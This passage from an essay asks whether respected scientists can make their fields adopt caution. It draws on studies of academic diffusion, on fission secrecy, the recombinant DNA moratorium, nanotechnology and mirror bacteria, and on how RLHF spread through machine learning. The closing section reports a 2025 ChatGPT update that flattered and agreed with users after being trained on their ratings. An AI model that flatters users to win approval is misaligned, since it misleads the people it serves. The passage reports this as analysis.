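| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

Hiring made a clear difference for every topic except deep learning. Morgan and colleagues suggest that their data may have missed some adoptions through hiring, or that deep learning was so popular that many professors took it up without a new colleague introducing it. If the second explanation is right, a safety method that plainly improves results might also spread without its advocates placing their students in good jobs, though advocates of a method with less obvious benefits would still need to do so.

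### Prestige in the spreading model

Morgan and colleagues showed that hiring can spread ideas, then simulated how far an idea would spread from each department. In each simulation, one department starts with the idea. Every department that has hired one of its graduates then has a chance p of adopting the idea, and each department that adopts it can pass it on in the same way. The simulation ends when a round passes with no new adoptions.

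Suppose p is 10%. A department with graduates at ten others will pass the idea to one of them on average, and to none about 35% of the time. A department with graduates at 50 others will pass it to five on average, and almost never to none. Ideas from prestigious departments therefore usually survive the early rounds, when ideas from other departments often die out.

Morgan and colleagues treat p as the idea's quality. They found that very good ideas spread widely from most departments, while weaker ones got much further if they started at a prestigious department. They summarised the trade-off with an adjusted probability:

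p* = −p / log(1 − d)

Here d is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. Ideas with the same p* reach about the same share of departments. By this formula, to spread as far as an idea from the top tenth, an idea from the fifth tenth needs a p about 6.6 times as high. If the idea from the top tenth has a 5% chance of passing between two departments, the other needs a 33% chance.

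They also ran a version in which ideas could jump to departments with no hiring connection, as they might through a conference or a published paper. This helped the least prestigious departments modestly but left the most prestigious with a large advantage. The real advantage could be bigger, because the model leaves out people's tendency to think better of an idea when it comes from a famous place.

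This is fairly encouraging for the theory that respected researchers can change the field. In the model, an idea's "quality" is only how easily it spreads. A safety practice that takes two months probably spreads badly, however useful it is, and ideas that spread badly gain the most from a prestigious start.

But the model makes adoption easy. A department can take up an idea after one contact and never drops it, whereas in Granovetter's threshold model many people adopt only after a good number of others have. A department also counts as an adopter once a single professor publishes on the topic, so a department with one AI safety researcher and 40 colleagues who ignore her has adopted AI safety. Morgan and colleagues therefore give good evidence about how a research topic can spread, but not about whether norms will change as a result.

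### Are older scientists harder to persuade?

If Planck was right that established scientists rarely accept new truths, advocates should spend their time on the young. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested his claim in *Planck's Principle* (1978), using the reception of Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Hektoen International, a medical history journal, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869.

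Scientists who held out against the theory were about ten years older on average than those who accepted it, so Hektoen International slightly overstates the case when it reports that age had no influence on acceptance. Age was still a poor guide to what any one scientist would do. For example, if three-quarters of a group accept a theory, the holdouts are ten years older on average, and the standard deviation of everyone's age is 14 years, then age accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in who accepts the theory.

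A later study found the reverse of Planck's principle in geology. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, sooner than younger ones. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) suggests that secure jobs made it easier for the older geologists to accept an unorthodox view. Job security could have the same effect on views about safety in machine learning, although both cases concern what scientists believed, not whether they would adopt a practice that slowed their work.

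Azoulay and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results with their own. A theory like evolution is so important that scientists can't easily ignore it, but in ordinary research an eminent person can more easily influence which questions and methods get attention. An older scientist may be willing to change her mind even if her presence discourages others from entering her field.

Recent work does find that age affects which new ideas scientists use and produce. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) analysed 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Experience may also help, since papers with a young first author and a more experienced senior author were especially likely to try them. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports a study by researchers there and at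 the University of Chicago which found that older scientists produce fewer ideas that disrupt their fields. The article's example is Einstein, who transformed physics in his twenties and later campaigned against quantum mechanics.

Older researchers may still be useful to safety advocates. Steimer's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, a University of Chicago account of related work, reports that older scientists are better at linking ideas that nobody had connected before, while younger ones are more likely to replace established ideas. Adding safety tests to an existing training method is closer to linking ideas than to replacing them.

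Mid-career researchers may be the best people to spread a new idea through a field. Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, found that biomedical researchers adopted mid-career innovators' ideas most, both overall and when the innovator was distant in their professional network. When the innovator was close, they adopted young innovators' ideas most. Young innovators tend to be near other young people, who are more open to new ideas, but mid-career researchers have more central positions in the network. A doctoral student might therefore persuade her own laboratory to test its systems, but need an established co-author to persuade other laboratories.

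### From medical schools to AI companies

Azoulay and colleagues warned against assuming that their results hold outside the academic life sciences. They expected that where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for using it would favour insiders when a leader dies. They partly checked this in subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, which need a lot of staff and organisation. The effects were about the same size, but those subfields were only a tenth of the sample, so the estimates were imprecise. Clinical trials are also a fairly poor stand-in for training frontier AI models.

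The outsiders in their study were mostly scientists who could apply for public grants and work in university laboratories. Someone who wants to change how companies train the most capable AI models needs far more computing power than most universities can provide. She has to join or persuade a company that has it, whose managers decide whether her project is worth the expense. A famous professor such as Yoshua Bengio can attract students to AI safety but can't give them access to a company's computers.

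Companies also choose projects partly by what they can sell, as Azoulay and colleagues noted about industrial research in general. If the most admired scientist at a frontier developer insists on two more months of tests, her managers will consider what a rival might release in the meantime. If she runs the company, she can order the tests herself, but her staff will be obeying an employer rather than copying a colleague they respect.

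Neither of the large studies can show how influence works inside companies. Azoulay and colleagues couldn't systematically identify scientists who worked for firms, and Morgan and colleagues followed only professors. A doctoral student who learned careful testing from her supervisor and took it to Google would not appear in Morgan and colleagues' hiring network, although she might influence frontier AI more than a classmate who became a professor.

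Some safety research needs much less computing power. A university group can look for faults in a model that a company has already released, or study a smaller model on its own machines. Newcomers can enter this work much as they enter a subfield of biology, and an eminent professor could plausibly encourage them or put them off. But if researchers found a serious fault in a company's model, the company would still decide whether to withdraw it.

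## Earlier attempts by scientists to make their fields more cautious

Studies of publications can show that eminent scientists influence what their colleagues work on, but not whether they can persuade those colleagues to hold back. Physicists tried this with nuclear fission in 1939, and biologists tried it with recombinant DNA in 1974 and with mirror-image bacteria in 2024. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology also urged caution, but many of the scientists they needed to persuade didn't accept that the danger was possible.

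### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In such a reaction, a neutron hits an atom's nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these hit other nuclei. If each nucleus sets off two more, about 80 rounds would split as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard didn't yet know which element, if any, would react this way.

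Leo Szilard patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, and that they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. They also suspected he wanted to make money from the patent. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that people at the time saw Szilard, perhaps accurately, as "kind of a crank".

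Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up Szilard's struggle at the 2013 meeting, and MIRI later published a 72-page case study by Katja Grace to check whether the usual story about him was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her main conclusions and warns that nobody had independently checked them. Szilard made several good predictions, but his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. He had more success persuading physicists to withhold results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. Historians mostly agree with this outline, and Weart's account helps explain the refusal.

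News that uranium nuclei can split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had no job or home, was there, as was Enrico Fermi, a new Nobel laureate and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. When Szilard suggested keeping fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a danger that would probably never arise, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

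On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris that he might send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea and published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists found the same thing in mid-March, just as German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller again pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi thought that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard's friends then tried to recruit other physicists. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr drafted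 a letter telling his institute in Denmark to wait, although he doubted that secrecy would work. By early April, the French were the main group that had not agreed to the plan.

Joliot cabled that he preferred to publish. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team worried that competitors would get the credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. A mistaken press report had also led them to think that Americans had already published the main result. And they found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

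This suggests that respected messengers help, although the evidence is a historian's guess about the effect of a letter that was never sent. Fermi and Bohr had agreed to cooperate, but the telegram to Paris went out in Victor Weisskopf's name. Szilard's group chose him because he was friends with one of Joliot's colleagues.

Secrecy is also an unusually hard norm to keep, because one publication ends it. If ten laboratories each have a 95% chance of staying quiet, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany went to their governments. Szilard seems to have delayed the Columbia group's papers by only a few weeks. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that he stopped Fermi from publishing on chain reactions,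 but Weart cites the papers that the group published that spring.

### How physicists came to accept censorship

The United States was still neutral in early 1940, and American physicists kept publishing. Szilard asked the government's uranium committee, which he had helped to bring about, to do something about secrecy. He suggested paying physicists who hadn't yet made a name for themselves, because they would sacrifice more than established ones by not publishing. The committee did nothing, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

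Szilard first held back his own paper on nuclear reactors. He also persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi did.

Weart thinks the secrecy about graphite, a form of carbon, may have mattered a great deal, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and struggled to get enough of the rare alternative. However, Ord reports that Soviet scientists published on the same properties, and that the countries that could have used the information apparently didn't notice. If so, both luck and restraint protected the secret. Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may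 have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, without realizing its relevance to bombs. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Their disapproval suggests that physicists were beginning to treat secrecy as a norm.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin who had discussed the problem at length with Szilard, organised the censorship. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he used his place on one of its committees to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks his committee controlled the publication of American fission research without government involvement.

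Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. This removed much of the reason to publish anyway, since physicists could keep quiet without losing credit for being first. According to a book review in Inference (2021), the Californian team that discovered plutonium that December submitted two letters about it to *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war.

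Physicists accepted in June 1940 what they had rejected a year earlier. The war is the obvious reason, since Szilard's arguments and standing had changed much less than events had. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months before, but felt that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". At the time, German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army.

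Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign was still a modest success, because it got physicists thinking about security and led to their first serious system for reviewing publications. Control of that system passed gradually from individual scientists to journals, then to civilian officials, and by 1943 to the army. The restrictions also spread beyond fission. TIME reported "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications and said that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Soviet scientists noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

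The scientists who set up the system of secrecy expected it to be temporary, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called "restricted data", which some people read as covering even weapon designs that private citizens had worked out themselves. The penalties for mishandling it included death. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how former bomb scientists campaigned against secrecy after the war. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had never worked on the bomb wrote a book about it from public sources, partly to show that secrecy was futile. Officials insisted that they drop the section on bomb design. Physicists had adopted secrecy voluntarily, but after it became law, many of them opposed it and could no longer repeal it.

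The campaign also asked for only limited caution. Szilard wanted to keep fission results from the Nazis, but he wanted his own side to pursue the research and later helped to build the first reactor. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, the most famous scientist alive, signed a letter, drafted largely by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Einstein's name got Roosevelt's attention, but Ord calls the uranium committee that Roosevelt set up in response badly run and short of resources. Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the bomb was built, and traces the real acceleration to a British report in 1941.

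### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA out of one organism and joining it to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Berg postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

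In 1973 a group of worried biologists wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked them naturally. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, to consider writing guidelines.

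The letter had highly credible signers, including James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique. The signers were asking colleagues to stop work that they were well placed to do themselves, so nobody could easily dismiss them as outsiders or suspect them of holding back their competitors. Berg later reported that scientists everywhere kept to the moratorium.

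About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. They recommended resuming most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. Researchers would do the more dangerous experiments in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The group recommended against doing a few experiments at all.

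The participants were hard to persuade, even with such eminent organisers. Watson now wanted the moratorium to end, and some others disliked the idea of formal rules. Then, on one of the last evenings, several lawyers explained that scientists and universities could face expensive lawsuits if a laboratory worker fell ill. Accounts of the meeting often say that this session shocked participants and made them more willing to accept restrictions. Fear of being sued may therefore explain at least part of the agreement.

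The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They applied to institutions that took NIH money, and researchers who broke them could lose their grants. The NIH cut the funding of Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval. Companies that didn't take public money were exempt, though many said they would follow the guidelines anyway.

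Scientists also had reason to fear rules stricter than the NIH guidelines. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, halted the riskier experiments. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the field, though none passed. Biologists who disliked the guidelines could reasonably see them as the least restrictive rules they were likely to get.

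The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. The NIH guidelines that followed stayed in force far longer, but the NIH began to relax them within three years, as experiments went on without the feared accidents and biologists came to think the original risks had been exaggerated. How much harm the precautions prevented is hard to judge, because the danger may have been small from the start.

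### Who chose the question at Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. The historians Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright later argued that the organisers had reduced a broad question about genetic engineering to a technical one about keeping bacteria inside laboratories. Molecular biologists could claim to be the experts on that question, so they kept most of the control over their own work. Berg acknowledged that the organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda.

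One defence of the narrow agenda is that a few days would not have been enough to settle whether anyone should alter human genes, while scientists could act on containment immediately. Jacob Steinhardt had likewise advised MIRI to offer researchers a well-defined problem. But if the respected members of a field lead its reform, they are likely to choose precautions that let the field carry on. In machine learning, this might produce many tests to run before releasing a system and little discussion of whether to build it.

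### Nanotechnology without Drexler

Eric Drexler, an engineer, had a much broader agenda and much less standing. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything by placing atoms one by one. He warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control, a danger that became known as "grey goo". That same year he helped found the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology. The institute later drew up guidelines for developers, including one against building self-copying machines that could survive in the natural environment.

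Nobody knew how to build such a machine, so chemists would have given up nothing by agreeing. But agreeing meant accepting that assemblers were possible, and the best-known critic of that idea, Richard Smalley, was more eminent than anyone on Drexler's side. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around the one it was placing, and that these would be too fat to fit. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

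Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, natural molecular machines that assemble other molecules. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make everything an assembler was supposed to make. *Chemical & Engineering News*, a chemists' trade magazine, published their exchange in December 2003. By the end, the argument had shifted from whether assemblers could work to whether it was responsible to talk about them, and Smalley was accusing Drexler and his allies of frightening children.

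Yudkowsky concluded from Foresight's experience that academics were hard to engage. Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, puts more of the blame on the advocates in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). They courted a popular audience before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of chemistry, the field most likely to supply them with recruits and funding. Chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly believed it had brought Drexler's side a lot of money.

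Muehlhauser saw the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue called its advocates frauds, kept them out of professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. This account comes from a history by an advocate of cryonics, who may be biased. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether bad manners had held back either field, since the ideas may not work.

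The word "nanotechnology" caught on much more than Drexler's ideas did. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and President George W. Bush signed a law in December 2003 that made it more secure. Muehlhauser, who mistakenly credits Bush with creating the initiative in 2003, writes that its organisers largely excluded Drexler. Most of the money went to chemistry and materials science that was feasible at the time, such as research on very small particles. Scientists had good reasons to keep the word, which attracted grants, and to avoid self-copying machines, which could scare the public and politicians.

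Nanotechnology did get some safety research. The 2003 law called for work on the field's social and environmental effects, and toxicologists studied whether tiny particles could damage people's lungs. These were sensible things to study, but they weren't the danger that had worried Drexler. Someone counting papers on "nanotechnology safety" would see growing concern and could easily credit it to the wrong people.

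Drexler's critics may have been right about the science, in which case ignoring his warning did no harm. The case is still relevant to Friendly AI because its early advocates made similar mistakes, including Yudkowsky's page that called a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". It also shows how an eminent scientist can hinder people who want caution, since a Nobel laureate who says that a danger is impossible gives everyone else an excuse not to look into it.

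### The warning about mirror bacteria

The most recent attempt, which has unusually distinguished advocates, concerns mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse this. It could not evolve from existing life, because too many molecules would have to change at once, but scientists might be able to build one.

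Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that scientists shouldn't create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria could escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them either. Adamala and colleagues couldn't rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They considered making the bacteria dependent on a nutrient not found in nature, but thought that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that someone could fairly easily remove it on purpose.

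The 38 authors included people who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, written by two of them, reports that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Most initially doubted that the risk was serious but changed their minds after examining it in detail. This counts against Planck's claim that established scientists resist new ideas, at least when they do the analysis themselves.

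Adamala and colleagues said that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria and that funders should say they won't pay for it. They also wanted governments and funders to prevent people from making certain components, including a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and to consider monitoring who buys the raw materials. But they wanted no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could be useful as drugs. Mirror bacteria might help to manufacture those drugs, but there are other ways to make them. Most researchers in the area could therefore accept the proposal and keep their projects.

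As in 1974, the advocates turned to funders and further meetings. Several of them helped plan events for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, according to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024). Scientists discussed mirror life in February 2025 at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, and the Paris meeting took place that June. Such meetings can create the expectations that a norm needs, because people learn what their colleagues think of the work, but they can't stop a laboratory that has its own money.

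The norm has not yet faced a hard test. Adamala and colleagues thought that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, and two of them have since put it at 10 to 30 years. Almost nobody could break the norm today even if they wanted to. The test will come if one of the missing steps becomes easy and a laboratory sees a valuable use for the result.

### Standing, enforcement and sacrifice

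The table compares the cases on the points that matter most for the theory.

| | Fission secrecy | Recombinant DNA | Nanotechnology | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' standing | Low for Szilard; eminent allies joined reluctantly | Very high, and inside the field | Low among chemists | Very high, some inside the field |
| What they asked colleagues to give up | Prompt publication | Some experiments, for a time | Machines nobody could yet build | Creating mirror organisms and some components |
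| Who could enforce it | At first nobody, then journals and the government | The NIH, through grants | Nobody on the advocates' side | Funders and governments, if they choose to |
| What happened | Failed in 1939, worked in 1940 | Researchers paused, then followed rules | The field took the name and left the agenda | Prominent scientists agreed; no hard test yet |
| How long it lasted | Weeks in 1939; secrecy from 1940 became permanent law | Seven months for the pause, decades for the rules | It never took hold | Since December 2024 |

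Eminent insiders led the moratorium that worked, and an outsider led the campaign that failed worst, as the theory predicts. But the successes also had somebody who could enforce them, and so few cases make the two explanations hard to separate. Fission is the most useful case for separating them, because the same people tried twice to keep the research secret. Szilard was hardly more eminent in June 1940 than in April 1939, and Fermi still disliked secrecy. But the war had become far more threatening in between, and Breit had got the journals to act together. These changes suggest that admiration for the advocates was not the main reason the second attempt succeeded.

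Eminence probably helped in a less direct way. Breit needed his membership of the National Academy to reach the editors, and Berg's committee had the Academy's authority when it approached the NIH. A graduate student with the same proposals might have failed. In both cases respected scientists used their standing to set up a rule, which then applied to colleagues who would never have followed their example.

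AI safety may also require people to give up more than these scientists did. Berg asked for a pause of months that applied to everyone, and the physicists who withheld papers at Breit's request kept their claim to have been first. Neither group had many sales to lose. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first major company based on recombinant DNA, in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. A company that pledges to delay an AI model gives up sales while its competitors go on selling.

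### How far four cases can be trusted

These cases are famous, and people tend to remember a campaign because it succeeded or failed dramatically. If a professor asked her colleagues to avoid some experiment in 1962 and they ignored her, she probably left nothing for historians to find. Suppose scientists had made 100 attempts to restrain their fields and ten had worked. If historians wrote about all ten successes but only five of the 90 failures, readers would know of 15 cases and think that two-thirds of such attempts succeed, when only one in ten did.

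Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk and partly because good sources were available. That is reasonable for someone looking for advice, but it makes his sample a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed. He also skimmed many of his sources, and said his views on the fields he studied less thoroughly, including nanotechnology, were especially likely to be wrong.

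Accounts of these cases can mislead even when the facts are right. Wellerstein told Grace that popular histories of the bomb give too much credit to Szilard and Einstein because they make good characters, while academic historians pay more attention to institutions. Anyone looking for evidence that respected individuals can change a field is likely to find the popular version first. The cases also aren't independent. Biologists now know about Asilomar and can copy it, so their response to mirror life is partly a test of whether scientists have learned from a precedent.

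Most of these fields also depended on public money or had a government ready to step in. The NIH could threaten to withdraw grants from almost any American university biologist, but no agency has similar power over a frontier AI developer with private investors. Biotechnology companies in the late 1970s may be a closer comparison, because they said they would follow the NIH guidelines although the NIH couldn't make them. They also wanted to avoid lawsuits and new laws, so even their cooperation is weak evidence that they respected Berg.

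In American medicine, the profession's leaders did much less. Doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but in the 1960s new treatments such as heart transplants, along with scandals over research on patients, raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians, philosophers and other scholars took up these questions and became known as bioethicists. Courts and government commissions turned to them for expertise in the 1970s and 1980s. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders had spent $10 million to $20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s, and he thinks it would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists.

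Medical training and hospital practice both changed within about a decade. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did. A 1983 survey of larger hospitals found that only about 4% had an ethics committee. A presidential commission published a model law for creating them, and the share of hospitals with one reached 60% by 1985. In 1988, the body that accredits American hospitals began to require a committee or an equivalent. The American Medical Association had opposed the idea.

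## Safety methods that spread through machine learning

Nearly all the leading AI companies train their models on human preferences, though no accrediting body has required it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the closest thing machine learning has to a test of the theory. Researchers who worried about advanced AI adapted it to modern systems and published it, and the rest of the field adopted it. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, has similar origins, as does testing models for dangerous abilities. These two practices are a useful comparison because neither helps a company sell its product as much as RLHF does.

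### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a number called a reward for each attempt and gradually does more of whatever earned high rewards. This works well for video games, which already have scores. It is much harder to write a scoring rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a program trained with a slightly wrong rule will learn to do the wrong thing.

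*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-written score with one that the program learns from people. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave a safety reason for the project. They cited Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell for the worry that AI systems' objectives might not match human values, and said that a way to communicate our real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing it. One of them, Dario Amodei, had argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the 2013 meeting.

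Their method has three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The program acts, and a person watches pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which clip is better.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices by giving a score to each moment of a clip.
3. The program practises earning high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

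If the scores in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being picked. A clip that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. During training, the penalty for each choice is −log P, where P is the chance the model gave to the clip the person picked. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave that clip a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave it 27%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, since a person can get even an easy comparison wrong.

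The main achievement was to make human feedback practical by reducing how much of people's time it took. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so 700 took an hour at most, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for one by hand. Christiano and colleagues cited experiments with human feedback going back to 2009, and described their own contribution as scaling the idea up to deep learning and much more complex behaviour.

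### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Developers of language models needed something like this because they had trained the models to predict the next word of a web page. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, such a model might answer with a list of similar requests, because a web page might continue that way.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 requests. OpenAI called the resulting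 models InstructGPT.

| What Ouyang and colleagues compared | Result |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT and GPT-3, both with 175 billion parameters | Contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time |
| The same, but with examples in GPT-3's instructions to help it | They preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time |
| InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion | They preferred the smaller InstructGPT |
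| Made-up information in tasks such as summarising a text | 21% for InstructGPT, 41% for GPT-3 |
| Toxic answers to requests for respectful ones | About 25% fewer from InstructGPT |
| Social bias | No significant improvement |

*Reshaping the AI Industry* doubted that the whole field would accept a safety method that made training take 10% more computing power. But even a company that cared nothing for safety would want RLHF, because people preferred the answers of a model trained with it to those of a model more than 100 times its size. InstructGPT did, however, do worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original training back in.

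OpenAI's Alignment team built InstructGPT, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had also worked on the 2017 paper. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers in January 2022, and that November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way for conversation. Meta used RLHF for its Llama 2 models in 2023, and the method soon became a normal part of making a chatbot.

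The timing doesn't fit very well with the theory that researchers copy those they respect. OpenAI and DeepMind were already among the most admired laboratories in the field in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. During those years, those two companies and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, did most of the work on training language models this way. Others adopted the method after ChatGPT became a commercial success. By then, language models had also improved a great deal, which made the method more useful.

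### What developers use now

By 2026, developers rarely relied on the 2022 recipe alone, partly because human judgements are slow and expensive. In late 2022 Anthropic introduced a version in which an AI compares the answers, guided by a written list of principles. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. This method is simpler to run and became popular with people who had little computing power.

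Another change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these largely on tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests, so the reward for these tasks no longer depends on anyone's preferences. They generally still use preference training to make the model pleasant and helpful and to teach it which requests to refuse.

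This history suggests that RLHF became a widespread practice without becoming a norm. When a cheaper or more effective method appeared, developers replaced RLHF with it or used both, and few colleagues would have thought to object that RLHF was the responsible choice.

### The method without its purpose

In 2023 a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, trained a small chatbot called Zephyr with direct preference optimisation, a descendant of RLHF. The team found that removing safety-related material from the training data made the model more helpful and raised its score on a popular benchmark. They published this version with a warning that it would probably produce problematic text if asked to.

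Larger companies do use preference training to make models refuse dangerous requests, so some of the safety purpose spread with the method. But the method rewards whatever people like, including flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the updated model praised and agreed with users about almost anything. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said this had probably weakened the training that limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the ratings were good.

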